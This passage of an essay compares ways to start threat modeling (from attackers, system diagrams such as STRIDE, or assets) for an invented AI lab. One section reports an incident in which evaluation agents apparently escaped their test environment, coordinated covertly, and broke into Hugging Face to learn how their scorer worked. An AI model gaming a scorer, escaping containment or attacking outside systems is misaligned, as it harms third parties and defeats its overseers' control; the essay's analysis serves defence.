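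The gang can lock the lab out of its code, training data and weights without reading them, and demand money to restore access. It may also copy customers' requests and threaten to publish them. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent the lockout, because the gang can scramble or delete an encrypted file as easily as any other. A recent backup that the gang cannot reach helps the lab recover.

Both the spies and the gang would attack the key service. The spies want to copy the key and leave everything running, while the gang would be happy to destroy it, since the lab could not then use its own encrypted weights. The lab should keep a spare key somewhere safe in case the gang destroys the original, but each extra copy is another one the spies could steal. This conflict would be hard to see if the lab had only written "protect the key".

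The gang will also give up if the lab is noticeably harder to break into than the next company. Modest improvements may therefore stop the gang, but they would only delay the intelligence service.

### The army and the hackers

These descriptions look useful partly because they are invented, as real attackers do not disclose details such as their budgets. Shostack doubted the approach in his "Security Briefs" column in the July 2008 issue of MSDN Magazine, a Microsoft publication for software developers. He wrote that starting from attackers works very well when the adversary is a foreign army with a known strategic doctrine, physical limits and weapons that take a long time to develop, but less well against a loosely organised group of anonymous hackers.

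The army's doctrine gives the defender some idea of what it will try, and its physical limits rule out some attacks. New weapons take years to develop, so the defender has time to revise the plan. Anonymous hackers are much harder to predict. Members come and go, one of them may publish a new tool overnight, and they may attack for money one month and for amusement the next. A team could still write a persona for such a group, but most of it would be guesswork.

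Shostack was also not convinced that "think like an attacker" is a reproducible process that people can be trained in, though some experts find it productive. A developer who has never broken into anything may imagine an attacker with a developer's habits, such as trying the documented features first. Shostack advised that a team that must start from attackers should probably use a small standard set of them, with written descriptions.

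That advice fits what Shevchenko and colleagues say about Persona non Grata, since written personas seem to make results more consistent. But personas don't supply the missing expertise. A developer can know that an attacker is patient and well funded without knowing how that person would get into the key service. ATT&CK helps more because the developer can look up what other attackers have done, although someone still has to judge whether a given technique would work on this system.

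The team may also leave an attacker out. Bodeau and colleagues give the example of a 2016 information security handbook from US financial regulators. The handbook covers people inside and outside a bank, with different abilities and motives, but by their reading it does not consider states. They note that a state might want commercial intelligence, or to do harm for national security reasons. A bank that worked through the handbook's attackers could miss both threats.

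Leaving an attacker off the list matters most when that attacker wants something different from the listed ones or starts from somewhere different. If the lab forgets about a second criminal gang, it loses almost nothing, because its precautions against the first gang will work on the second. But a team that considered only the intelligence service might protect the weights well from copying and have no backup of the training data.

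### States as a known worst case

Frontier labs can reply to the doctrine objection that their worst-case attackers, the intelligence and military hacking services of a few powerful states, resemble Shostack's army more than his hackers. These services are large organisations with budgets, long-term aims and habits. Governments and security companies have investigated their operations for years, and ATT&CK contains many of the findings. RAND, a US research institute, sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, with the best-resourced state operations at the top.

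A lab is also better placed to start from attackers than the maker of a mass-market program, because it is protecting its own systems and knows roughly why someone would attack them. If it can decide how much money, skill and time its defences should withstand, it doesn't need to know which state is interested or predict the exact method.

This is a good but limited reply. It makes step two much easier for one attacker, and gives the lab a standard that it can't easily meet by accident. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of frontier companies as roughly enough to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not states. That is one analyst's judgement, but no one could make it without some description of what states can do.

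The reply is weaker for attackers' behaviour than for their resources. Public knowledge of state operations comes from the ones that somebody discovered, and the best services presumably get caught least often. A defender who studies Sandworm learns a lot about an attack that ended in a very visible power cut, but may learn less about a service that wants to copy a file unnoticed.

Preparing for the strongest attacker doesn't necessarily protect against other threats. The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. A month earlier, Anthropic had accidentally made the source code of its Claude Code application public. A state might use the contractor route, but so might other attackers, and the code leak happened without an attacker.

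### When the model is the attacker

A list of attackers made up of states, rivals and criminals would not have covered a break-in that happened in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act on a computer. It intended to isolate them from the internet, and had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' actual abilities.

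According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

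Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and used records that OpenAI supplied. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. They did not check OpenAI's report, which OpenAI did not show them before publication.

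An attacker-centric team would want to know what the agents were after. Many had been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, though it too reports that mistaken beliefs about the scorer kept many of them going. In both accounts, the agents wanted to do well on a test, not to get money or a foreign government's secrets. Anyone at Hugging Face listing the motives for a break-in would have been unlikely to include that one.

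OpenAI had already considered its models a possible source of trouble. Its controls addressed uncontrolled network activity and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. By its account, those controls balanced security and usefulness according to its "understanding of the threat at the time". That understanding was out of date, and the controls did not adequately allow for a large group of agents that cooperated and found flaws nobody knew about.

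Before the incident, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also warned that an internally deployed model might become an insider threat, and gave the example of a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. The guess about the attacker was sensible, but the example was a poor guess at this model's goal. The essay's broader recommendation, that companies assess each internal model by its capabilities and the internal systems it can reach, has held up better because it doesn't depend on guessing the model's goal.

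OpenAI also changed its view of an attacker's resources, and now says organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, happen one step at a time, or are limited by how much a few people can attend to. A team estimating what a criminal gang can do would normally make all three assumptions, perhaps without writing them down. OpenAI expects outside attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, so the descriptions of the gang and the intelligence service need revising as well.

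For the invented lab, the model would be a fourth attacker. Its goal is whatever the lab asks it to do, or whatever it mistakenly takes the request to mean. Its resources are its abilities, multiplied by the number of copies running. Its starting access is whatever the lab has given it. The diagram would also need a test environment, which it currently lacks. The lab has already listed the model as its most valuable asset, so it needs to protect the weights from theft and also protect its other files from the running model.

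More information alone would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's own chronology supports this. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, and on 27 June, after an alert, on-call staff decided they did not need to stop a test run. Leaders handling another security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. By then OpenAI had better evidence about this attacker than most companies ever get about a foreign intelligence service, but that evidence had not reached the people who needed it.

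The catalogues are more useful here than the personas. OpenAI says that the agents behaved in ways familiar from coordinated human attacks, such as gaining more privileges and moving from one system to another, and that limiting access and separating systems remain as important as ever. A defender could have checked for those behaviours without knowing who would be responsible. But the catalogues don't fit perfectly. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a separate catalogue of techniques that insiders use, with observable human indicators that help to identify them, and those indicators may be of little use when the insider is a program.

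A lab has one advantage over this attacker, because it can run the model again and watch. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This is the company's own measurement, and that setup included protections it had left out in July to see what its models could do.

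## Starting from the system's design

Few teams can study an attacker as closely as OpenAI, which could run its model again and watch what it did. A system-centric team starts with the system it is building, which it can study directly. W3C lets its groups choose their own threat modeling method, but it expects every threat model to describe the system and include a diagram of its components and the data flowing between them.

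Microsoft has documented its version of this approach in unusual detail. In his 2008 paper, Shostack gives it four steps:

1. Draw the system.
2. List the threats to each element.
3. Decide how to deal with each threat.
4. Check the result.

### Drawing the system

In Microsoft's data-flow diagrams, rectangles stand for outside parties, circles for processes (running programs), pairs of parallel lines for data stores, and arrows for flows. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries. Shostack says Microsoft chose this type of diagram because it is easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve data moving through a system.

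*Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 magazine article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, including Shostack, gives the fullest instructions. Its example is a system that collects accounting files from salespeople and stores the analysis in a database. In the first diagram, data goes into the database and nobody reads it. The customer hadn't mentioned a reader, but there must be one, and readers matter for security. The article therefore recommends checking that every data store has a writer and a reader, and that a process handles every transfer, since data can't move from a person to a disk by itself.

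The invented lab's diagram breaks both rules. It shows nothing writing to the training data store, and the researcher's changes reach the code store without passing through any program. A better diagram would add an outside source of text, a program that collects the text, and a program that accepts code changes. Leaving out the collector is serious because an outsider who wanted to plant misleading text would probably go through it. Still, the sixteen original elements are enough to show how the method works.

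Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. At the lab, there are obvious boundaries between the customer and the inference service, between the researcher and the code, and around the key service, which shouldn't give the key to every program that requests it. Sensible engineers could disagree about whether a boundary separates the weight store from the inference service, since the lab runs both but only the inference service handles text from strangers.

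### The six types of threat

The team then applies STRIDE to each element.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example at the lab | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Another program poses as the inference service and asks for the key | Outside parties, processes |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters the training data | Processes, stores, flows |
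| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A researcher changes the training program and later denies it | Outside parties, processes |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to someone with no right to it | Someone on the network reads customers' requests | Processes, stores, flows |
| Denial of service | Stopping or degrading a service for its users | A flood of requests overwhelms the inference service | Processes, stores, flows |
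| Elevation of privilege | Gaining abilities that nobody granted | A customer's request makes the inference service run the customer's own commands | Processes |

Each type of threat violates a property the lab wants its system to have. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service violate integrity, confidentiality and availability, the three objectives the asset team used. The other three violate authentication (knowing who someone is), non-repudiation (being able to prove who did what) and authorisation (limiting what each person may do).

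*Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a 2007 blog post by Microsoft developer Larry Osterman, explains the last column. A store only holds data, so it has no privileges for an attacker to raise. An attacker can impersonate a customer, and a customer can deny having sent a request, but it makes little sense to talk about elevating a person's privileges inside the system.

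Shostack says the table came from an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities by Hernan and Michael Howard, and that it focuses on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates. He expects other organisations to extend or replace it. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a textbook chapter, points out that STRIDE has no category for physical harm, such as a badly configured medical device injuring a patient. An AI lab has a similar problem if a customer persuades its model to explain how to make a weapon. The request may be authorised, the connection secure and the reply unaltered, so the harm doesn't clearly fall under any of the six types.

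### Fifty-five entries

The number of entries depends only on how many elements of each kind the diagram contains.

| Kind of element | Number at the lab | Threat types for each | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Processes | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Stores | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Flows | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Total | 16 | | 55 |

These figures follow Hernan and colleagues. Osterman also counts repudiation as a threat to stores, mainly because attackers may delete or flood the logs that would prove what they did, which would bring the total to 58. Correcting the two faults in the diagram would add one outside party, two processes and three flows, for a total of 78 under Hernan and colleagues' rules.

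Fifteen of the 55 entries repeat the asset team's table. The nine entries for the stores cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the weights, the code and the training data, and another six cover the customer's requests and the replies. "Information disclosure from the weight store" means the same as "someone copies the weights", and neither describes how an attacker would do it. The system team's advantage is in the other forty entries, which cover the people, the programs and the remaining flows, where an attack on the weights would probably begin.

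Most entries need no work. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, Threat Modeling PlaySound* applies the method to a small Windows function that plays sounds. The function's diagram has ten elements, which produce 33 entries. Osterman warns that many are identical and some irrelevant. The finished analysis, *Threat Modeling Again, Presenting the PlaySound Threat Model*, dismisses all fifteen entries for data flows because the flows stay inside a single process, which Windows already protects. It also dismisses repudiation because there is no requirement to prove who played a sound.

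Osterman filed five bugs. Four concern the stores, where an attacker could, for example, alter a sound file. The fifth concerns the command that tells the function what to play. He had dismissed that flow as a target for interception, but the command comes from an untrusted source, so the function has to check it. He caught this only because he returned to the flows when he analysed the process that receives them.

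Osterman thinks the method lets people with relatively little training produce competent threat models. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) disagrees to some extent, describing methods like STRIDE as needing significant manual effort and expert knowledge. The sound example suggests that each is right about a different part of the work. Anyone can generate 33 entries from a table, but dismissing 15 of them in one sentence takes knowledge of how Windows separates programs, and a beginner could easily dismiss the wrong ones.

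### From one entry to a control

Suppose the lab's team reaches information disclosure on the flow from the weight store to the inference service, where someone on the internal network could record the file as it travels. The team might mark the entry as finished too early because the file is encrypted and the recording would be useless without the key.

But the key also travels to the inference service, on a different arrow. If that connection is unprotected, an eavesdropper who can record one flow may be able to record both and decrypt the weights. The team has to consider the two entries together, and an element-by-element checklist doesn't encourage that. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, nobody can yet show that individually safe components remain safe when combined.

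The inference service needs the weights, so the lab can't eliminate the flow and has to mitigate the threat. In slides from 2008, Shostack notes that inventing a new mitigation is riskier than applying a standard one, and a standard one is available here. Both flows can use encrypted connections that require each machine to prove its identity with a digital certificate before any data is sent.

Hernan and colleagues would then have the team ask whether the technology can mitigate the threat and whether people would use it here. The first question is easy, but the second is less certain because the weights are a very large file, and an engineer restarting a failed service at three in the morning may turn off the protection to save time. So the lab should also configure the store and the key service to refuse any unprotected connection.

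The team files this as a bug and describes how the two services must behave. A tester can check that behaviour by recording the traffic during a transfer and by requesting the key from a machine without a certificate. The recording should be unreadable and the request should fail.

A patient intruder who takes over a recognised machine would still get through. That threat should be listed under the inference service and needs its own control.

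### Why Microsoft simplified its process

Before Microsoft settled on this way of threat modeling, it tried more than one new process a year for almost a decade, according to Shostack's slides. Shostack (2007) writes in *The trouble with threat modeling* that most of the processes Microsoft had taught were long and complex, with as many as eleven steps. They had worked for experts but not for the novices who came later.

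Listing assets was one of the steps novices found hard, as with the graphics library. Jargon also put people off. Experts used words like "repudiation" as if everyone should know them, which implied that the process was not for beginners. In his 2008 paper, Shostack estimated that most practitioners had received at most two hours of threat modeling training in the previous few years.

Teams that did get started had trouble knowing when to stop. Nobody had told them how detailed the diagram should be or how many threats to find. Few people asked to see the results, so there was little pressure to keep them up to date.

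The four-step process addressed these complaints fairly directly. Teams began with a diagram, which developers already knew how to draw. The table of threat types gave some structure to what had been open brainstorming, and Shostack (2007) reported in *STRIDE chart* that brainstorming worked better that way. The table also let teams tell when they had covered everything on the diagram. They recorded threats as bugs and controls as features, so they could track both with the systems they already used.

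Microsoft also moved away from starting with attackers. The slides describe its new process as "based on software, not attacker". Shostack found that "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, who were reluctant to admit it. He suggests that security experts try to think like a professional chef to understand the engineers' difficulty.

These are good reasons for a company that asks all its engineers to do threat modeling, but they are mostly about what engineers can manage, and they don't show that a diagram reveals more threats than a list of assets does. When a reviewer of the 2008 paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approach was right, Shostack replied that he claimed only that it was useful. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case the method turned up a design issue that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later, but they worked at Microsoft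 and their article has no comparison group. Microsoft also reduced the jargon, improved the training and built new tools at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the starting point.

For AI systems, Microsoft has since gone back to starting with assets. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, which it published in 2026, tells teams to "start with assets, not attacks". Its examples include users' safety, their trust in the system and the integrity of an AI agent's actions, none of which would appear as a box on a data-flow diagram. The next step is still to understand the system as it really operates, not as the design documents describe it.

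### Which entries come first

The method doesn't rank the lab's 55 entries by importance, so disclosure of the weights in transit appears alongside denial of service on the researcher's connection to the code.

Shostack usually recommends starting at the trust boundaries, because he finds that threats tend to cluster there. In his slides, the minimum is to apply STRIDE to every element that touches a boundary. With boundaries at the customer, the researcher and the key service, the lab's team would examine both outside parties, the code store, the inference and key services, and four flows, for a total of 31 entries.

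The shorter list omits the flow that carries the weights to the inference service. If the team also draws a boundary between the weight store and the inference service, the list includes that flow and the store, and the total rises to 37. Whether the list covers theft of the weights in transit therefore depends on whether the team draws that boundary, and sensible engineers could disagree about it.

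Hernan and colleagues recommend giving some attention to a similar flow that stays inside a boundary, but less than to an exposed flow. They say a strict theorist would ignore it, while a practitioner would object that anything can fail. They also note that the diagram may be based on a wrong assumption, such as that a program and its database are on the same machine.

Microsoft's AI guidance advises another way to rank the list, which is to set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood only to decide what kind of response a threat needs. A failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a widely used system, so multiplying a large impact by a small probability can be falsely reassuring. Under this rule, disclosure of the weights would rank near the top wherever the team drew its boundaries. But the team would first have to take a short list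 of important assets from the asset-centric approach.

### What the diagram leaves out

Suppose the lab pays a cloud company to run its key service. Since the lab no longer controls the service, the service changes from a circle to a rectangle on the diagram, and its entries fall from six to two. The total drops from 55 to 51, but the lab is not obviously safer and knows less about how someone might steal the key.

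Hernan and colleagues treat whatever is across a trust boundary as an outside party that may do anything. This is useful because it makes the team consider what would happen if the supplier sent the wrong key or gave the right one to somebody else, but it doesn't help the team judge how likely either is.

When a supplier's library runs inside the lab's own inference service, by contrast, the service keeps its six entries, because Shostack counts all the code a team is responsible for as a process, no matter who wrote it. The team may still have to take the supplier's word for some of the answers. In *Getting Started With The SDL Threat Modeling Tool* (Shostack, 2009), an imaginary team records its dependence on a supplier's library and has a tester check that the library is up to date and that the supplier is sending security notices. These precautions are sensible, but they only deal with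 flaws the supplier has already found.

Diagrams are also poor at showing missing controls. At the lab, the arrow from the key service looks the same whether or not the service checks which machine sent the request. In the experiment in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024), participants analysed software significantly better with diagrams, but the paper lists their failure to show absent features as an open problem.

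People are also hard to represent. Shostack wrote in a 2008 paper that failing to model them leads to problems such as phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake emails and websites. The lab's diagram allows for someone impersonating a researcher, but it doesn't show why a researcher might type her password into a fake login page. It also has no arrow for the conversations about research that would interest the rival company.

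### A diagram that changes every week

Diagrams take work to make and maintain. Shostack reports that four people took several months to diagram the data flows of a large online service. *An Extensible Framework for Architecture-Based Data Flow Analysis for Information Security* (2024) cites an earlier study which concluded that the diagrams are good for evaluating security, but that tools to make them easier to create and maintain are missing.

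In 2008, Shostack asked researchers for ways to derive diagrams from code and check whether the two still match. Common tools still don't do this. *ThreatForest* (2026) reports that diagramming tools such as OWASP Threat Dragon suggest threats from a drawing but do not take source code as input. Someone has to notice when the system changes and update the diagram.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* describes the threats to a component as permanent, provided that the diagram is accurate and the design doesn't change. Those conditions are reasonable for a Windows sound function, but an AI lab that changes its infrastructure every week would rarely meet them.

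Shostack recommends threat modeling at the start of a project, as the team works on each feature, and again before release, rather than redoing everything after each change. Between those points, the team should watch for changes that add a trust boundary. For example, a program whose settings an administrator used to type in might start receiving them over the network.

This works well for a product with planned features and release dates, but much of an AI lab's infrastructure is not part of a product. Suppose a researcher copies the weights to a temporary environment to run some tests. This isn't a new project, feature or release, so she has no obvious reason to think about the threat model. An environment with one process, one store and two flows adds 15 entries that nobody will consider. If someone creates one like it every week and nobody removes the old ones, the diagram will be missing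 195 entries after three months, more than three times as many as it started with.

For a lab trying to protect its weights, this is probably the most serious limitation of starting from the system. An unranked list at least includes the important threats, and a rectangle for a supplier reminds the team that the supplier exists. A forgotten copy of the weights produces no entries at all. (The lack of an arrow for conversations is just as serious for research ideas, but keeping the diagram current wouldn't fix it.)

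Shostack's advice to work from the top down helps with part of the problem, because a diagram of the whole lab with a dozen or so elements will change less often than detailed diagrams of each team's work. He also warns that small models made separately by different teams are very hard to combine, as Microsoft found in the mid-2000s, so one group should probably be responsible for the overall diagram.

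That group still needs to find out about the temporary environments. At the invented lab, any machine that runs the model from an encrypted copy has to request the key from the key service. Each week the group could compare the machines that requested the key with the ones on the diagram, and investigate any that don't match. This would miss a copy that somebody had already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

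## What comparisons of the three starting points have found

NIST warns that the starting point can bias an analysis. This is plausible, since a team probably gives most of its attention to whatever it considers first. But the warning is not evidence of how many threats a team misses, or of which starting point leads it to miss the fewest.

Bodeau and colleagues compared methods by reading their documentation, as part of a US government programme on the security of financial companies. They found that no existing framework met the programme's needs, so they extended one. Their survey can help a company choose a method that suits its purpose, since planning a war game takes different information from testing a design. But documentation only describes what a method asks people to do, so researchers also have to watch people use a method to learn what they overlook.

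### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) compared threat modeling methods in 2015 and 2016. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, reports that more than 250 people modeled two small systems, an aircraft maintenance application and a group of drones. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another method and applied it to the other. The researchers compared the results with the types of threat that professionals had identified.

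STRIDE starts from the system, and Persona non Grata starts from attackers. Security Cards are harder to classify, but 33 of the 42 cards concern the attacker's motives, resources or methods. The other nine concern effects on people, which is the closest any of the three methods comes to starting from assets.

| Method | Starts from | Teams | What the teams found | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
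| STRIDE | The system | 13 | Fewer types of threat than with Security Cards | Varied greatly |
| Security Cards | Mostly attackers | 23 | The most types, with many false positives | Varied substantially |
| Persona non Grata | Attackers | 17 | A limited set of types, with few false positives | Most consistent |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, yet Shevchenko and colleagues say that Security Cards help identify almost all types of threat. Both can be true if the first describes a typical team and the second describes all the teams combined. In a hypothetical study, 23 teams could each find only four of ten types of threat but together find all ten. Some of Security Cards' lead may also come from having the most teams, and so the most chances for somebody to think of an unusual threat.

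A company usually has one team analyse a system once, so the typical team's result matters more to it. If it can afford a second team using the same method, that team is more likely to add something with Security Cards than with Persona non Grata, where it will probably repeat most of the first team's list.

The SEI also had 108 students apply Persona non Grata to the drone scenario in teams of three or four, then merged the teams' personas. One merged picture shows a vengeful engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, a deceitful drone follower, a hacker who wants recognition and an angry activist. All five attack the lead drone, for example by intercepting its communications or crashing it to ruin the company's reputation. Although the students started from attackers, their combined work is largely a list of ways to attack one important asset.

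The researchers counted a threat as a false positive if it was not on the professionals' list, and Mead notes that such threats may be mistaken or just unusual. Before July 2026, a team that wrote "our test agents break into another company to learn how the scorer works" would probably have had that threat counted as a false positive.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to STRIDE. The SEI was interested in the early stages of a project, but Mead says STRIDE is meant for a slightly later stage, when there is enough of a design to draw. Some of the variation between STRIDE teams may therefore come from differences in what they drew. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied STRIDE on its own with 57 final-year master's students. Shevchenko and colleagues summarise the results as a moderately low rate of false positives and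 a moderately high rate of missed threats. So the threats a STRIDE team lists tend to be real, but the team can't assume the list is complete, even if it has filled in every entry for every element.

The participants' level of experience is unclear. Mead describes them as novices, returning practitioners and professionals, but *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) calls them student teams. Her slides on the pooling study use the same three categories for people enrolled in introductory courses, so the professionals in the main comparison may also have been taking a class. The results are therefore better evidence about people learning a method than about teams that have used one for years.

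The SEI's hybrid of cards and personas uses all three starting points (Mead, 2017, *Advanced Threat Modeling*). The team agrees on a business goal and the assets before using the cards, and at the end it labels each remaining threat with a type such as spoofing. The SEI believed the hybrid would give more complete and consistent results. But when a medium-sized project tried it, the SEI tailored the method to what the project's managers wanted, and could not draw general conclusions from the trial.

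### New York City Cyber Command

None of the SEI's three methods starts from an organisation's assets. Center of Gravity, which began as a 19th-century idea in military strategy, does. It works in five steps:

1. State the organisation's long-term objective.
2. List the assets that support it, and pick the one on which all the others depend. This is the center of gravity.
3. Work out what that asset does, what it needs in order to do it, and what could interrupt those needs.
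4. For each of these weaknesses, ask who or what could take advantage of it and what they would need.
5. Plan defences against them.

The method defines an asset as any system, service or tool relevant to the objective, which is as broad as the definitions Shostack complains about. But the second step reduces the list to one item, so the team doesn't have to analyse all of it. Attackers come in only at the fourth step, and the method gives foreign hackers, insiders and badly trained staff the same motive, which is to exploit the weakness. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) calls the method "risk-first".

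*The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, describes teaching this method in 2017 to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. They made up 37% of the command's staff and averaged almost 15 years of experience, but none had applied a threat modeling method before. After a one-hour class, each spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job, and took about 37 minutes on average to produce a defence plan.

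The 25 plans contained 147 measures. The participants judged that 33% were new, 31% improved on something the organisation already did, and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders reviewed the plans and thought that 24 would address the threats they listed, though only 16 had enough detail for immediate use.

The organisation then carried out some of the plans, and the researchers checked the results after 120 days:

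- It required a second proof of identity, in addition to a password, for 80 accounts. Attackers in a foreign country tried to take over seven privileged accounts, and this requirement stopped them at five.
- It installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors revealed 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of which were critical.
- It invited outside researchers to look for flaws in a web service for 24 hours. Seventeen took part, and they found three that the organisation had not known about.

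This is much stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the SEI's classroom results, because the attacks were real. It shows that two hours of threat modeling helped an organisation that had never done any, but not that the organisation should start from assets. The study had no comparison group because the researchers could not take staff away from their work for long enough to teach a second method, and they accept that another method might have done as well or better.

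The measures that worked also suggest that the starting point was not decisive. Asking for a second proof of identity is standard advice, and a team working from attackers or from a diagram would very likely have suggested it too. The participants also didn't fully master the method. Thirty days later, only 13 of the 25 could identify a critical capability (the method's term for what the asset does) in a test question, and 17 could identify a critical requirement (what the asset needs). Much of the benefit may have come from asking experienced people to think about their own systems for an hour and then acting on what they said.

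Immediately afterwards, 23 participants found the method useful in their daily work, and 24 did after thirty days. Stevens and colleagues point out that people who have worked closely with researchers tend to answer favourably, and that the volunteers may have been the most interested staff to begin with. It is therefore more informative that 21 people had put at least one of their measures into practice within thirty days, although they reported this themselves too.

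The study also shows that the choice of asset can depend on who makes it. Sixteen of the 18 technicians named a digital tool, such as a firewall or a server, as their center of gravity. Four of the six support staff named something less tangible, such as relationships, funding or policies. The leaders considered 22 of the 25 choices accurate for the person's own responsibilities, so most of the differences were not mistakes. At the invented lab, an engineer might choose the machines that train the model, while a finance director might choose the contract that pays for them.

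This variety helped four participants realise that the organisation relied too much on personal relationships, which could disappear when people changed jobs. Two wanted formal agreements instead. A data-flow diagram would not show a relationship such as a friendly contact at the police department. But an organisation that wants one threat model would first have to agree on an asset, and a technician who picks the firewall is analysing a defence rather than what it protects.

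The results partly counter the complaint about inventories. Four participants said that listing their assets let them understand their responsibilities. But one of the two who did not find the method useful complained about cloud services, because part of what he had to protect was at a supplier's site and he didn't know where.

### An AI platform for hospitals

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, tested an asset-centric method on an AI system. Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, asks the user to name a key asset and the security property that matters most, such as the confidentiality of data. The user then draws the system with ready-made symbols for 72 kinds of asset, and the tool looks each one up in published catalogues of attacks on AI, including ATLAS, and suggests threats.

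This answers Shostack's objection that assets don't lead to threats, because the catalogues link the two. It works only for attacks already in the catalogues. The tool finds the assets by reading the user's diagram, so the user still has to model the system first.

In the test, four experts made a threat model of a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it, and identified 44 threats. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. Seven people with no knowledge of cybersecurity then learned the tool from a video and tried to recreate the experts' threat model. Two had degrees in data science, three had degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one was a lawyer.

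The experts judged that four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats, including the pharmacist, who had found it hard to identify the assets. That is impressive for people who had never heard of a threat modeling tool. The other three missed some, although von der Assen and colleagues write that participants effectively identified all potential threats. The tool's catalogue of 96 threats also included all 44 that the experts had found, so someone who drew every component and accepted every suggestion would have listed all 44 without understanding any of them. The participants' contribution was to reject the suggestions that didn't apply, and the results show little about how well they did that, except that users still had to discard less relevant threats.

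No group worked without the tool or from another starting point, so it's unclear how much of the results came from starting with assets and how much from having the answers in a database. Participants rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, with scores from 45 to 85.

The second trial gives stronger support for starting with assets. A legal advisory company was considering whether to have a language model draft its objection letters. The tool found ten assets in the diagram but displayed only four, because the company had chosen confidentiality as its goal and customer data as its key asset. It suggested six threats to customer data, and the user excluded those that arise while a model is being developed, leaving three. One of these, theft from the existing customer database, was already familiar, so the company concentrated on customer data leaking through the prompts and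 sensitive material appearing in the letters. Choosing an asset early saved a lot of work, but nobody examined threats to the integrity of the letters. The company accepted this because an adviser would read every letter before it went out.

### Why the starting point is hard to isolate

Each of these studies tested a whole method, and methods differ in much more than their starting point. STRIDE comes with a checklist, Security Cards with a deck of prompts and ThreatFinderAI with a database. If STRIDE teams vary more than persona teams, the cause could be the diagram, the checklist or the training. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) notes that some methods, such as PASTA and OCTAVE, cover a whole risk assessment, while STRIDE helps find security issues in software, so comparing their lists of threats would not be quite fair.

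Other experiments are narrower. One, judging by its title, is about whether people accept a kind of attack tree that also shows defences, not whether it helps them find threats. The 2022 replication compares two versions of STRIDE, both of which start from the system. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) sets out the plan for an experiment on a later step, in which people judge whether a given threat is real, with or without a diagram and advice from a language model. The hypothesis was that people who trusted the model's first answer would accept more false threats.

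Stevens and colleagues mention several older comparisons that used students, fictional scenarios or questionnaires about how effective a method seemed. A method can seem effective because it is easy to follow, and a team can't tell which threats it missed. Small practice systems are also a poor guide to large ones. A team can keep a whole aircraft maintenance application in mind, so it may find the same threats wherever it starts. In a company with three hundred systems, the starting point affects which ones anyone examines.

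A better experiment would give every team the same description of a system, the same catalogue of attacks and the same amount of time, and vary only the starting point. Skilled testers could then attack the system, so that the score didn't depend on what a panel of experts had thought of. To test NIST's suggestion of a second pass, half the teams would switch starting points midway and the other half would keep theirs. Without that second group, any improvement might come from the extra time.

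### The invented lab from three directions

The lab was invented to illustrate the methods, so the three passes over it can't settle the matter, but they do show how a second starting point might help.

| Starting point | Finds first | Misses | Which pass catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
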